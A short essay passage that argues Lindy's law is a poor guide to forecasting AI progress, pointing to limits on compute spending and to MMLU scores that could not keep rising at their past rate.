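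We also know more about AI than a passer-by knows about the geyser. Part of the trend comes from companies spending several times more on computing every year or two, and they can't do that indefinitely. Someone with good estimates of future budgets, chip supply and algorithmic progress should use them and give Lindy's law little weight. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* agrees in principle and objects to people who predict a plateau without making such estimates.

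Lindy's law works even less well for a single benchmark. On MMLU, the best score rose from 44% to 86.4% in the two and a half years to March 2023. If it had kept rising at that rate for another two and a half years, it would have reached about 129%. People also ask about the last 5% when scores are already high, rather than at a random point in a benchmark's history, so they are much more likely than the passer-by at the geyser to have arrived near the end.
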